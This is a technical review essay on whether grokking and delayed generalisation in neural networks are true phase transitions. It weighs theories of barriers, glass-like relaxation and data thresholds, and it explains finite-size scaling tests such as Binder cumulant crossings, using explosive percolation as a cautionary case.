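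*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) also supports the predicted effect of more data. It treats learning as compression, in which a more complex rule is worth using only if it shortens the description of the data enough to offset its added complexity. The paper predicts that networks will move from simple shortcuts to more complex features as the training set grows, and the networks tested followed the predicted sequence. The control parameter is the amount of data, so the result is not evidence for a transition in training time.

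### Barriers, searches and noise

Researchers cannot tell when a network will reach a solution just from knowing that it has the lowest free energy, because "a free energy is not a rate" (Dong, 2026, *The Kinetics of Training*). Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested singular learning theory on small networks, including whether differences in free energy predict the rate of change. Across the tests, some results followed known scaling laws, but others deviated from the theory.

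Dong, an independent researcher, proposes a rate law modelled on nucleation. Under this law, an ability that depends on several parts appears only when all the missing parts form together, and the rate falls exponentially with the number missing. In small transformers, a five-part mechanism with three parts missing took only 1.19 to 1.37 times as long to complete as a three-part mechanism built from scratch. In language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, removing one part left a median of 17 per cent of the ability, whereas 50 to 83 per cent would have remained if the ability were proportional to the number of parts.

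These results support the idea that some abilities need several parts at once, but a long wait can occur without a barrier. One of Dong's tasks is to determine whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Knowing all but one of those bits is no better than guessing, so partial solutions do not reduce the loss. The network has to search a flat landscape, and known results about such searches also predict exponentially long waits. The nucleation interpretation also assumes that the network explores its current region thoroughly before leaving it, which Dong has not proved.

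Dong also tested whether the noise in ordinary training acts as a temperature. In a system at a true temperature, the size of the fluctuations and the response to a small push must agree, as they do in the Curie–Weiss magnet. None of the six training settings that Dong tried as a temperature control passed this test. Mini-batch noise is thus only loosely comparable to heat, and we can't assume that a training run follows the equilibrium state as it changes. Dong had to add artificial noise to all the weights to get a usable temperature, which could then be used to dissolve selected mechanisms in a trained network.

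## Is grokking a discontinuous transition?

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported grokking in small transformers trained on tables of simple operations, such as addition modulo a prime number. Each number had its own token, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. They trained on a random share of each table and tested on the rest. The networks soon fitted the training examples, but their test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent only after much more training. This took longer when the training share was smaller.

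In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) describe one randomly chosen training run on addition modulo 113. The network had perfect training accuracy by step 200, but its test loss didn't begin to fall until step 3,500. It generalised well by step 6,000.

Such a run raises two questions. The first is whether the equilibrium state jumps as some condition varies, such as the amount of data. The second is whether a network on the long plateau is in a metastable state, with a barrier between it and the better solution. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the other, and published accounts disagree partly because they address different questions. Zhao also points out that grokking experiments usually have no built-in limit of infinite size, which a strict answer to the first question requires.

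### A transition neuron by neuron

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) makes the most detailed case for a jump at equilibrium. In its main example, a student network with N hidden neurons learns from a teacher whose output depends on only one direction in a d-dimensional input space. The output is the input's component along that direction plus a smaller cubic term. The student trains by gradient descent with weight decay and added random noise until it reaches equilibrium.

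The order parameter is the overlap Φ between one neuron's input weights and the teacher's direction. It is near 0 for a neuron that does not respond to this direction and near +1 or −1 for one that has specialised in it. The probability of an overlap Φ is proportional to e^(−d·S(Φ)), so the input dimension d corresponds to the number of spins in a magnet.

Two effects determine the shape of S. Weight decay favours Φ = 0, while the network's remaining error pulls neurons towards the teacher's direction. Rubin and colleagues call the strength of this pull the effective interaction:

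u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN).

Here n is the number of training examples, σ² is the strength of the noise and σ_a² sets the typical size of the output weights. With everything else fixed, doubling the data quadruples u and doubling the width halves it.

For small u, the only lowest point of S is at Φ = 0. When the cubic term has a coefficient of −0.3, two more minima become level with it at u ≈ 30.2. They lie near +1 and −1 instead of growing out of zero, which makes the transition discontinuous. The theory has three phases:

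1. Below the critical value, all the neurons fluctuate around zero overlap. The network can still adapt to the data, but only gradually.
2. In a mixed phase, some neurons have specialised and the rest have not.
3. At still larger u, all the neurons have specialised.

Rubin and colleagues compare the specialised neurons in the mixed phase to droplets. Each droplet that forms in a compressed vapour relieves some of the pressure that would turn the rest into liquid. Similarly, each neuron that specialises reduces the network's error, which weakens the pull on the others to specialise. The minima therefore stay level over a range of u while the share of specialised neurons grows, so the average can change gradually even though each neuron changes abruptly. In their calculation for modular addition, the remaining error shrinks by about 30 per cent across the mixed phase, as σ² falls from 0.227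 to 0.175.

The experiments support the predicted threshold. The smallest networks had 150 inputs and 700 neurons, with 3,000 training examples and σ_a² = 8/700, so u reaches 30.2 at σ² ≈ 0.18, where the networks began to learn the cubic term. Rubin and colleagues then increased the number of inputs, the width and the amount of data together, keeping u the same, and trained 200 networks at each size. The change became sharper as the networks grew, as it should at a true transition.

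The control parameters in Rubin and colleagues' theory are the amount of data, the noise and the width. Training time isn't one of them, because the theory describes networks that have already settled. The theory also replaces the training set with an average over all possible inputs, an approximation they acknowledge "washes out" the generalisation effects of grokking. Their modular-addition calculation uses the complete addition table, so there are no unseen examples to test. The theory therefore predicts a jump in the specialisation of neurons, not in test accuracy. In an experiment with finite datasets, they found similar specialisation alongside a gap between training and test performance, but they do not derive the delay between memorising and generalising from the theory.

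### The amount of data at which generalising becomes cheaper

Varma and colleagues used a different argument to derive a threshold in the amount of data. They suppose that a network contains two mechanisms that give the right answers on the training set, one that memorises the examples and one that applies the general rule. Weight decay favours whichever mechanism needs smaller weights to give equally confident answers. Each new example increases the size of the weights needed for memorising but not for applying the rule. Above a critical dataset size, the rule needs smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. Grokking also requires that the network learn the rule more slowly than it memorises the examples.

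Varma and colleagues used this explanation to predict an effect they call "ungrokking", which they then confirmed. When they took a network that had learned addition modulo 113 from all 12,769 examples and continued training it on a much smaller subset, its test accuracy collapsed. The dataset size at which this happened barely depended on the strength of weight decay, as they had also predicted.

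Whether the best solution jumps at the critical size depends on how a mechanism's output grows with its weights. In a simplified model, multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^κ. If κ is at least 2, the best network uses only the cheaper mechanism, so the solution switches abruptly when the costs cross. If κ is less than 2, it uses both, in the ratio

(P_mem/P_gen)^(2κ/(2 − κ)),

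where P_mem and P_gen are the weight norms that the memorising and generalising mechanisms need for the same output. At κ = 1.2 the exponent is 3. The general rule then contributes eight times as much as memorising if it needs half the norm, 1.3 times as much if memorising needs 10 per cent more, and an equal amount if the costs match. This change is smooth.

In experiments, the transition looks more smooth than discontinuous. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and at least six ended with middling test accuracy. The final accuracy after ungrokking also varied smoothly with dataset size. However, the networks all had the same architecture, and a discontinuous transition can look smooth in a finite system. The results are therefore evidence against a visible jump in these networks, but they don't rule out one that would emerge in larger networks.

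The results also differed greatly between the two directions, which looks like hysteresis. One network trained from scratch reached about 70 per cent test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that started from the general rule still had this accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. In a related comparison on small datasets, networks that started from random weights always ended with a higher training loss than those that started from the general rule, so they had not found the best available solution.

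But slow learning could produce the same difference. Some of the networks trained from scratch stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before they generalised fully. Varma and colleagues expect that more would have generalised fully with longer training. To establish hysteresis, an experimenter would have to show that the gap between the two directions persists in much longer runs.

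### Which solution is preferred, and when does the network reach it?

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* uses a different measure, the complexity λ from singular learning theory. If two basins (regions of parameter space) fit the training data equally well, the theory favours the one with the smaller λ. The paper proposes that grokking is a move from a memorising basin with a large λ to a generalising basin with a smaller one.

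Its formulas do not establish this order. For a two-layer network that squares its hidden units' inputs, with modulus p and K hidden neurons, they give at most pK/2 for memorising and K(3p − 1)/2 for generalising. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, these are about 27,000 and 81,000, which is the reverse order. However, the two values are not directly comparable, since the first assumes that the hidden weights are frozen and the second is a reference value that a trained network may fall below. The better evidence is a measurement over 100 seeds, in which the estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell, while test accuracy increased sharply.

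Even if the order is right, it does not explain when the switch happens. The dataset stays the same throughout a training run, so the preferred basin does too. The paper treats the timing of the switch as a separate question about training dynamics. A network could spend a long time in the less favoured basin because a barrier holds it there, or because it moves slowly.

### Glass without a barrier

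Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked for such a barrier directly. They compare grokking to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to settle into an ordered arrangement. The glass can then relax slowly towards a more stable state. In this comparison, memorisation is the rapid cooling and generalisation is the slow relaxation.

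They trained a one-layer transformer on half of the 4,489 examples in an arithmetic table modulo 67. They then measured how much of the space of possible weights corresponds to each combination of training loss and test accuracy. The logarithm of this volume is the entropy. Ordinary sampling would seldom reach rare combinations, so they used a method that pushes the network away from combinations it has already visited often. Once the network visited all combinations about equally, they could calculate the relative volumes from the strength of the pushes. For modular addition, this took 60 million updates, or about 6,000 GPU hours.

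A barrier would appear as a band of low entropy between memorising and generalising networks with the same training loss. Zhang and colleagues found none for x + y or x² + y, the two tasks on which the transformer grokked. Generalising networks filled a much larger volume than memorising ones, yet ordinary training kept the network in the small memorising region for a long time. On a third task, x³ + xy² + y, the trained transformer never generalised. The highest-entropy states for this task also failed to generalise, although some states reached about 20 per cent accuracy, compared with 1.5 per cent for random guessing.

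Two further experiments fit the glass account. When Zhang and colleagues held the norm of the weights at 30, grokking almost disappeared and training stayed close to the equilibrium curve. They also built an optimiser that steers the network towards states with high entropy. With this optimiser, the network learned modular addition in around 2,000 steps, about as many as with the standard one, but test accuracy rose almost as soon as training accuracy did. The norm of the weights rose to about 175 in this run, so small weights are not necessary for generalisation.

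Zhang and colleagues conclude that grokking is not a first-order transition. Their results are good evidence against a large barrier in the networks they sampled, but the broader conclusion goes too far for several reasons:

- **The energy leaves out weight decay.** They use the training loss alone as the energy and keep the weights finite with fixed limits. In the theory of Rubin and colleagues, weight decay helps to create the competing minima, so sampling without it may miss a barrier.
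- **Test accuracy may hide the barrier.** Two networks with the same loss and accuracy can have very different weights. The map combines all such networks, so a continuous path on the map does not guarantee a continuous path between the weights. Zhao also considers an order parameter most convincing when it is not the quantity that needs explaining.
- **A smooth equilibrium curve is weak evidence.** They found that the equilibrium test accuracy varies continuously with training loss. But the loss plays the part of energy, and even at a discontinuous transition an average can change smoothly with energy, as the volume of boiling water does with the heat supplied.

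The glass comparison also needs an explanation for the network's slow movement. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to weak gradients, which give the network little guidance once it fits the training data. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) notes that an entropy map does not describe this movement directly. The map shows that generalising solutions are plentiful, but not how long training should take to find them.

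### Escape from a deliberate trap

Ersoy and Wiesner explain grokking as mini-batch noise carrying a network over a barrier. They tested this explanation on the three-layer linear network described earlier, which had 170 parameters and two features to learn, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8.

To create a trap, they trained a network with weight decay strong enough to remove the weaker feature. They then reduced the weight decay to β = 0.32 and continued training. Networks with random starting weights learned both features in about ten epochs, or passes through the data. A trapped network took about 5,500 epochs to recover the missing feature. One that had lost both features took more than 10,000 epochs to recover them, one at a time.

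If noise carries a network over a barrier of height ΔE, the average waiting time τ should follow the same kind of law as nucleation:

ln τ = constant + ΔE/T, with T proportional to (learning rate)/(batch size).

A higher learning rate amplifies the noise, while a larger batch averages it out. The logarithm of the waiting time should therefore rise in a straight line with the batch size divided by the learning rate. Ersoy and Wiesner tested five learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005, with 50 seeds each, and a straight line fitted the results with R² = 0.991. (An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit.)

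This result is weaker than it looks because the batch size was always 64, so the experiment tested only the learning rate. Lower learning rates also slow down processes that have no barrier. If the waiting time were inversely proportional to the learning rate, a straight-line fit at the same five values would still have an R² of about 0.91. The reported fit is better, but with five points the difference is not decisive. Varying the batch size at a fixed learning rate would be a stronger test.

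The paper's barrier heights do not match its own equations. It gives a minimum barrier of 0.003 for the weaker feature, with the top at a learned strength of 0.41. Solving the equations for three layers and β = 0.32 puts the top at about 0.093 and the height at 0.028. This β is above the equal-loss point of 0.295 derived earlier, so the supposedly trapped state has a lower loss than the learned state, by about 0.020. According to the equations, the network therefore escaped from the best state into a metastable one. A figure caption instead gives β = 0.03 for these runs. At that value, the learned state would have the lower loss, but the barrier would be only about 0.00002.

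The slope of the fitted line implies a much higher barrier, 0.15 ± 0.05. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the difference to the many other directions in which the weights can move. But in their formula, this effect adds a constant to ln τ and leaves the slope unchanged. The experiments show that a network can stay in a poor state for a long time and then leave it abruptly, but they do not establish the barrier's height.

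This is also probably not the same phenomenon as grokking in modular arithmetic. Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately placed their networks in the trap, whereas Power's networks reached their plateau through ordinary training. A linear network also cannot memorise the noisy data in these experiments. In the run that most resembles grokking, which used only 25 training examples, the training error stayed on a plateau too and fell at the same time as the test error. In grokking, the network has already fitted its training data before the test error falls.

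That run may not have involved mini-batch noise. The stated batch size of 64 was larger than the training set, so every step used all the training examples unless the batches repeated some. Weight decay was also very weak, at β = 0.0025, which gives a barrier of about 10⁻⁸ for a feature of strength 0.8. Slow movement away from a nearly flat region seems at least as likely.

Grokking does not require mini-batch noise. Varma et al. and Zhang et al. used the whole training set at every step, and their transformers still grokked. Optimiser instabilities could in principle cause a similar disturbance, but Varma et al. did not see them in most of their experiments.

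### A continuous transition in training time

Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, describe a second-order transition instead, with training time as the control parameter. In their simplest model, each input is a single number. Positive examples lie above ε and negative ones below −ε, with an empty gap between them. The student learns a boundary b, and without weight decay gradient descent moves it towards the average x̄ of the training inputs:

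b(t) = x̄ + (b₀ − x̄)e^(−t).

Suppose ε = 0.1, x̄ = 0, the boundary starts at b₀ = 1 and the smallest positive training example is 0.3. The training error reaches zero at t = 1.20, when the boundary passes 0.3. At that time, new positive examples between 0.1 and 0.3 are still misclassified. If examples become exponentially rarer away from the gap, as Žunkovič and Ilievski assume, the test error is about 9 per cent. The test error reaches zero at t = 2.30, when the boundary enters the gap.

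Just before this moment, the test error falls in proportion to the time left, so its critical exponent is 1. In a second model, the examples fill two balls in D dimensions and the exponent is (D + 1)/2. In both models, the error approaches zero without a jump. Some training sets never lead to perfect generalisation. With two examples of each class and ε = 0.1, the boundary ends up inside the gap for only about 20 per cent of training sets.

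The singularity is exact, but it arises because the data have a sharp edge. The boundary moves smoothly, and the position it converges to stays fixed throughout the run. If the examples became gradually rarer without a gap between the classes, the test error would have no singular point of this kind. Žunkovič and Ilievski connect their models to rules with infinitely many inputs, provided that each output depends only on nearby inputs. Their simulations of one such rule agreed qualitatively with the second model. They show that delayed generalisation can be continuous, but they do not identify a change in equilibrium.

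### Experiments that would separate the accounts

The clearest test of a barrier would be to save a network at several points on the plateau, make 100 copies of each saved network, and continue training the copies with different mini-batches. If generalisation requires a rare random escape, the average remaining time to generalise should be the same for every save point, and the times for individual copies should vary widely. If the network is relaxing slowly, copies saved later should need less time, and copies saved at the same point should generalise at similar times.

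The existing evidence for modular addition favours slow relaxation. In the run that Varma and colleagues followed, the general rule's contribution was already growing between steps 200 and 1,500, long before the test loss started to fall. Their measure of this contribution is imperfect and tends to overestimate it, but steady growth on the plateau does not fit a transition triggered by one rare event.

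Changing the training settings would be another test. Under the law that Ersoy and Wiesner propose, doubling the batch size squares the exponential factor in the waiting time. If weight decay drives the change instead, halving the weight decay should roughly double the delay. Varma and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. With these settings, a weight subject only to weight decay shrinks to 37 per cent of its size in 1,000 steps, so a delay of a few thousand steps is plausible without any barrier. *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds* also explains grokking without a barrier, by comparing the speeds of memorisation and generalisation, which depend on the number of parameters.

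None of these tests would determine whether the equilibrium jumps as the amount of data varies. Determining that requires networks of several sizes at equilibrium. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) proposes a size test for grokking. For the transition that Rubin and colleagues describe, the distribution of neuron overlaps should have separate peaks near the threshold, with fewer neurons between them in larger systems. At a continuous transition, the new peaks would emerge from the peak at zero.

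Another possible explanation for the apparent conflict between Rubin and Zhang is that Zhang's networks were too far from the threshold to have a barrier. The barrier at a discontinuous transition can disappear beyond the spinodal. Zhang and colleagues trained on half of the table, whereas the critical dataset size in Varma and colleagues' experiments was below about 12 per cent. Repeating the entropy measurement with much less data, and with weight decay included in the energy, would test this explanation. A barrier that appeared near the threshold and grew with network size would support a discontinuous transition, even if ordinary grokking runs never have to cross it.

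## How can a phase transition be told from a steep curve?

A single curve cannot show whether a change is a phase transition or a smooth crossover. Only a true transition keeps sharpening as the system grows, so finite-size scaling uses a series of tests that compare systems of increasing size. The early tests are for whether there is a transition at all. It makes sense to ask whether the transition is continuous or discontinuous only if the results pass those tests.

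### Choosing a size and looking for sharpening

The experimenter first chooses a size variable and an order parameter. Increasing the size should leave the system otherwise the same, as adding iron to a block does. If no variable meets this condition, or if the only available measurement is a test score, the procedure can't be used.

Near a continuous transition at f_c, the order parameter m should depend on the control parameter f and the linear size L as

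m = L^(−β/ν) · F[(f − f_c)·L^(1/ν)],

where β and ν are critical exponents and F is the same function for every size. The width of the change therefore shrinks as L^(−1/ν), so if ν is 1, doubling L halves it. Zhao proposes a formula of this kind, with an extra term for small systems, as a target for theories of emergence in neural networks.

If the curves keep the same width as the system grows, they show no sign of a transition. But sharpening alone is weak evidence of one, because a crossover also sharpens until the system is larger than its longest correlations.

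### Curves that cross at one point

A stricter test uses the Binder cumulant, which the physicist Kurt Binder introduced in 1981:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²).

The angle brackets stand for averages over many measurements. In a magnet well above its critical temperature, the magnetisation m follows a bell curve around zero, for which ⟨m⁴⟩ = 3⟨m²⟩² and U = 0. Well below the critical temperature, m is always close to +m₀ or −m₀, so ⟨m⁴⟩ = ⟨m²⟩² and U = 2/3.

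The factor L^(−β/ν) cancels in this ratio, so U depends only on (f − f_c)·L^(1/ν). At f = f_c that product is zero for every L, so the curves of U for all sizes cross there. In the Curie–Weiss magnet, U is about 0.27 at the critical temperature, T = 1, for both 100,000 and a million spins. At T = 0.999 it is 0.33 for the smaller magnet and 0.45 for the larger one, and at T = 1.001 it is 0.22 for the smaller and 0.15 for the larger.

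*Spectral optimization of spherical lattices* (2026) located the critical field of a quantum magnet with up to 10,242 sites by finding where the curves for different system sizes cross. The curves also overlapped after rescaling with ν = 0.630, the known exponent of the three-dimensional Ising model. Real crossings do not coincide exactly because small systems deviate from the scaling formula, so *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories* (2026) uses them only to estimate the critical point. The test fails if the curves do not meet, or if their crossings keep drifting as the systems grow.

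Some neural networks pass this test. In the student–teacher network studied in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, the curves for different matrix sizes cross at a critical step size. *Do Hopfield Networks Dream of Stored Patterns?* (2026) reports a crossing in a network that stores patterns and retrieves them from imperfect cues, where the control parameter is the number of stored patterns relative to the size of the network.

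Rescaling curves until they overlap is less reliable when the exponent is unknown. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* analysed its loss curves with two laws for how the correlation length grows, a power law and a law that grows faster than any power. The power-law fits gave large values of the exponent ν, which the paper interprets as support for the faster law.

### A susceptibility peak that keeps growing

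The susceptibility, N·Var(m)/T for a magnet of N spins, should peak near the transition, and the height of the peak should grow as a power of the system's size. At a crossover the height levels off as the system grows, as in the earlier example of a magnet in a weak field. But a crossover may look like a transition if the peak levels off only at sizes larger than those tested.

The growth rate of the susceptibility peak also gives a first hint about the order of the transition. At a discontinuous transition, the system divides its time between two separate values of m, so Var(m) stays roughly constant and the peak grows in proportion to N. At the Curie–Weiss magnet's continuous transition, a hundredfold increase in N raises the susceptibility only tenfold. *Frustration without Glass* (2026) used slower-than-proportional growth as evidence against a discontinuous transition in a model of a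 disordered network.

### Testing the order of the transition

If two phases coexist, the distribution of the order parameter or the energy should have two peaks. The valley between them should deepen as the system grows, and a single system should switch back and forth between the peaks. A single peak at every system size favours a continuous transition.

Coexistence can also make the Binder cumulant negative. Suppose that a share w of the measurements lies at +m₀ or −m₀ and the rest lie at zero. Then

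U = 1 − 1/(3w),

which is negative when w is below one third and equals −2.3 when w is 0.1. In a real system the values near zero fluctuate slightly, which limits the dip. These fluctuations shrink as the system grows, so the dip deepens in proportion to N. In the earlier Landau example with a jump, the minimum is around −10 for 1,000 spins and below −100 for 10,000. *Hilbert Space Fragmentation and Ashkin-Teller Criticality in Fluctuation Coupled Ising Models* (2019) points out that a negative minimum confirms a discontinuous transition only if it grows at this rate.

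Hysteresis is the remaining sign, provided that the gap between the two directions persists when the control parameter changes very slowly.

All these signs can mislead in small systems. *Ashkin-Teller criticality and pseudo first-order behavior in a frustrated Ising model* (2011) reports negative Binder minima and double peaks in the four-state Potts model, a magnet whose units have four equivalent states, even though its transition has been rigorously proved to be continuous. In another magnet, *Ashkin-Teller criticality and weak-first-order behavior of phase transition to four-fold degenerate state* (2017) reports two peaks in the energy on lattices up to 128 sites wide but only one at 256 and above. A sign can also appear only in larger systems. *Role of further-neighbor interactions in modulating the critical behavior* (2016) describes a case where the negative minimum first appeared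 at a width of 128 and then deepened, but notes that even this does not prove a discontinuous transition.

### Explosive percolation, a jump that was not there

The best-known mistake of this kind concerns percolation, the appearance of one giant cluster as links are added between the nodes of a network. If the links connect random pairs of nodes, the giant cluster appears when there are half as many links as nodes, and its share of the network grows continuously from zero. In 2000, Dimitris Achlioptas suggested drawing two possible links at each step and adding only one. The "product rule" adds the link whose two clusters have the smaller product of sizes. This slows the growth of large clusters and delays the transition until there are about 0.888 links per node.

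In *Explosive percolation in random networks* (2009), Achlioptas, D'Souza and Spencer announced that this change made the transition discontinuous. They described their simulations as "conclusive numerical evidence", as *Critical behavior of two-choice rules* (2023) recounts. In networks of n nodes, the largest cluster appeared to grow from at most √n nodes to at least n/2 while the rule added no more than 2n^(2/3) links. That is 2 per cent of n for a million nodes and 0.2 per cent for a billion. The growth was therefore more abrupt in larger networks, as it would be in a discontinuous transition.

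The following year, da Costa, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2010), in *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous*, simulated a closely related rule with two billion nodes, which were still too few to show whether the transition was continuous. They then numerically solved equations for an infinite network and found that the largest cluster's share of the nodes grew from zero as a power of the distance from the threshold, with an exponent of only 0.0555, or about 1/18. In a network of 10¹⁸ nodes, the first link past the threshold would therefore produce a cluster containing about (10⁻¹⁸)^(1/18), or 10 per cent, of the nodes.

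Riordan and Warnke (2011), in *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous*, supplied the proof, which covers every rule that chooses among a fixed number of random nodes at each step. They note that da Costa and colleagues had assumed a continuous transition at the outset. Their own argument has three steps:

1. If a fixed share of the nodes lies in clusters of at least k nodes, a giant cluster must form within about n/k further links, up to a constant factor.
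2. A cluster of about k nodes has a good chance of surviving that long, since each step affects it with a probability of only about k/n. Nodes that pile up in one range of cluster sizes therefore leave a lasting share there at the threshold. These shares cannot add up to more than 1, so no such pile can form in the ranges with very large k.
3. A jump would need a fixed share of the nodes in large clusters just before the threshold. Since they cannot pile up at any large size k, they would have to be in clusters much larger than k. But those would merge into a giant cluster too early, before the threshold.

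A real jump is possible if the number of candidate links grows with the number of nodes, n, according to *Explosive Phenomena in Complex Networks* (2019). Growth as slow as log(log n) is enough. For 10¹⁸ nodes, log(log n) is still below 4, so no practical simulation could distinguish such a rule from one with a fixed number of candidate links.

Explosive percolation also produces double peaks and hysteresis. *Explosive Percolation Obeys Standard Finite-Size Scaling in an Event-based Ensemble* (Li, Wang and Deng, 2023) traces these anomalies to differences between runs. Each run has its own threshold, and the thresholds spread over a range proportional to N^(−0.50), while the critical behaviour around each one occupies a narrower range proportional to N^(−0.74). With a million nodes, the first range is about 28 times as wide as the second, ignoring constant factors. At any fixed number of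 links, most runs are therefore well before or well after their own transition, which produces two peaks. When Li and colleagues measured each run relative to its own largest jump, one peak remained and the standard scaling formula fitted.

### The tests applied to grokking

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, by Yuda Bi and colleagues, applies this sequence of tests to small transformers that learn addition modulo a prime p. The size variable is p, and the control parameter is the fraction f of the addition table used for training. The network, the optimiser and the weight decay stay the same throughout.

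For the order parameter, Bi and colleagues run the trained network on examples it has not seen and record the activity in its last hidden layer. They measure how much this activity varies along each of 128 independent directions and calculate

m = ln(variation in the five strongest directions / variation in all the others).

The measure m is 2.2 if the five strongest directions account for 90 per cent of the variation, and 9.2 if they account for 99.99 per cent. Networks that have grokked modular addition represent numbers with a few regular patterns, so m should be high for them. This measure describes the network's internal state instead of its accuracy, as an order parameter should.

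The main experiment used 13 primes, 10 training fractions and 50 seeds for each combination, for a total of 6,500 runs. A follow-up focused on the region around the transition and added larger primes.

| | Main grid | Finer grid |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Crossing of the Binder curves | 0.390 | 0.418 |
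| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| ΔAIC against a smooth crossover | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Binder minimum, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |
| Two peaks across seeds | Not reported | Absent |

The curves became steeper as p increased, and their crossings did not drift significantly with p. To test for a crossover, Bi and colleagues fitted the height of the susceptibility peak with a power of p, which grows without limit, and with a curve proportional to 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off. Such fits can be compared using the Akaike information criterion (AIC). If they have the same number of parameters, ΔAIC is n·ln(ratio of squared errors), where n is the number of data points. With one peak per prime, the levelling curve's squared error was about 2.4 times that of the power law on the main grid and 16 times on the finer one.

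These results are better evidence for a transition than a steep curve at one value of p, but each has a weakness. The crossing moved by 0.028 between the grids, more than the spread on the finer grid. The fractions nearest it on the main grid were 0.35, 0.40 and 0.50, so interpolation could explain much of the shift. The finer grid's narrow range may also partly explain its smaller spread, since crossings scattered at random between 0.36 and 0.46 would have a standard deviation of only 0.029. Bi and colleagues also excluded crossings outside the main cluster.

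The comparison with a crossover depends on the curve chosen to represent the crossover. The expression 1 − e^(−bp) grows at most in proportion to p, so it fits badly if the peak initially rises faster than p, even if the peak would later level off. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this simple alternative.

They also define susceptibility unusually, multiplying the variance of m by the number of seeds, which is always 50, whereas physicists multiply it by the size of the system. Because 50 is constant, the test shows that the variance itself grows with p. In the Curie–Weiss magnet at its critical point, the variance shrinks as the system gets larger. But m has no upper limit, so its variance could grow simply because larger primes produce a wider range of values.

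### Why the order is unresolved

On the main grid, the extrapolated Binder minimum was close to zero, which suggests a continuous transition. On the finer grid, the two largest primes, 307 and 397, had negative minima, which suggest a discontinuous one. But the distribution of m across seeds had a single peak at both primes. Bi and colleagues therefore do not conclude whether the transition is continuous or discontinuous.

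A few unusual seeds could explain both results. If 48 seeds have m = 2 and two have m = 10, the cumulant is −1.25, although almost all the networks are in the same state. A measure that is always positive can have a negative cumulant only if its largest value is more than three times its smallest. Bi and colleagues looked for two groups of seeds of similar size, separated by a clear gap, so a handful of outliers would not count as a second group. They also checked whether the result held after they trimmed the extreme values. In their view, the order of the transition would be unresolved if trimming weakened the cumulant's minimum and the distribution did not have two peaks.

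The figure of −0.67 comes from extrapolating along a straight line in 1/p, which assumes that the minimum approaches a finite value. At a discontinuous transition, the minimum should keep deepening in proportion to the size of the system. The two primes differ by a factor of only 1.3, which is too little to show whether it does. Given the behavior of the Potts model, the negative values could even be compatible with a continuous transition.

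The single peak does not settle the question either. A weak discontinuous transition can show one peak until the system is larger than its correlation length, and 50 seeds may be too few to reveal a shallow valley between two peaks. Critical exponents could help, but Bi and colleagues' estimates of 1/ν ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which primes they compared, and the full set of primes spans less than a factor of ten. Bi and colleagues did not test for hysteresis.

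### Is p a size, and are seeds an ensemble?

Bi and colleagues varied the modulus p because changing the number of layers or neurons would produce a different kind of network. Using only primes keeps the structure of the task similar as p changes, since a composite modulus such as 12 contains smaller cycles. The steady crossings give this choice some support.

The analogy with a larger block of iron is still imperfect because the network does not grow with the task. Its internal representation has 128 dimensions, and every prime on the finer grid is larger than 128. As p increases, the network has to represent more numbers in the same space. Bi and colleagues expect this limit to matter only at primes far larger than those they tested, but the negative minima appeared only at the two largest primes in their range. Repeating the experiment with a network twice as wide would show whether the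 minima depend on the ratio of p to width.

Training time does not grow with the task either. Every run had at most 40,000 steps with 512 examples each. At f = 0.4, a run of that length goes through the training set about 18,000 times for p = 53 but only 325 times for p = 397. Near the boundary, some networks might have generalised with more time. Varma and colleagues found a much smaller critical dataset size, below about 12 per cent of the table. Their networks and methods were different, but the gap suggests that the boundary may mark what training achieves within 40,000 steps instead of a change in the equilibrium state. Running the networks ten times longer would test this, because a boundary set by the time limit should move to smaller fractions, while an equilibrium boundary should not move.

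Another problem is the source of the fluctuations in the Binder cumulant and the susceptibility. In a magnet at equilibrium they come from heat, but here they come from differences in the starting weights and the course of training. The variance also leaves out the effect of which examples the network received, because all 50 seeds for a given p and f used the same training examples. One unusually helpful selection of examples could shift all 50 results together. Training on several selections for each combination of p and f would separate this effect from the differences between seeds.

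As in explosive percolation, results can form two peaks even at a continuous transition. This can happen if each seed has its own threshold, because networks at the same fraction f can then be on opposite sides of their thresholds. Two-peaked results across seeds, which researchers also report in language models, are therefore not enough to show that two phases coexist. Researchers could adapt Li and colleagues' method by giving each seed a series of growing training sets, finding the fraction at which its m rises most, and comparing seeds at equal distances from that point.

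### Two claims without a size test

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, by Noah Hong and Tao Hong, uses training time as the control parameter. They trained a character-level model with 3.6 million parameters on a small collection of Shakespeare's writing, with five seeds. At around epochs 230 to 250, the average length of its correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and several other statistics changed at the same time. They tested only one model size and left finite-size scaling to future work, so the study does not test whether the change becomes sharper as the model gets larger.

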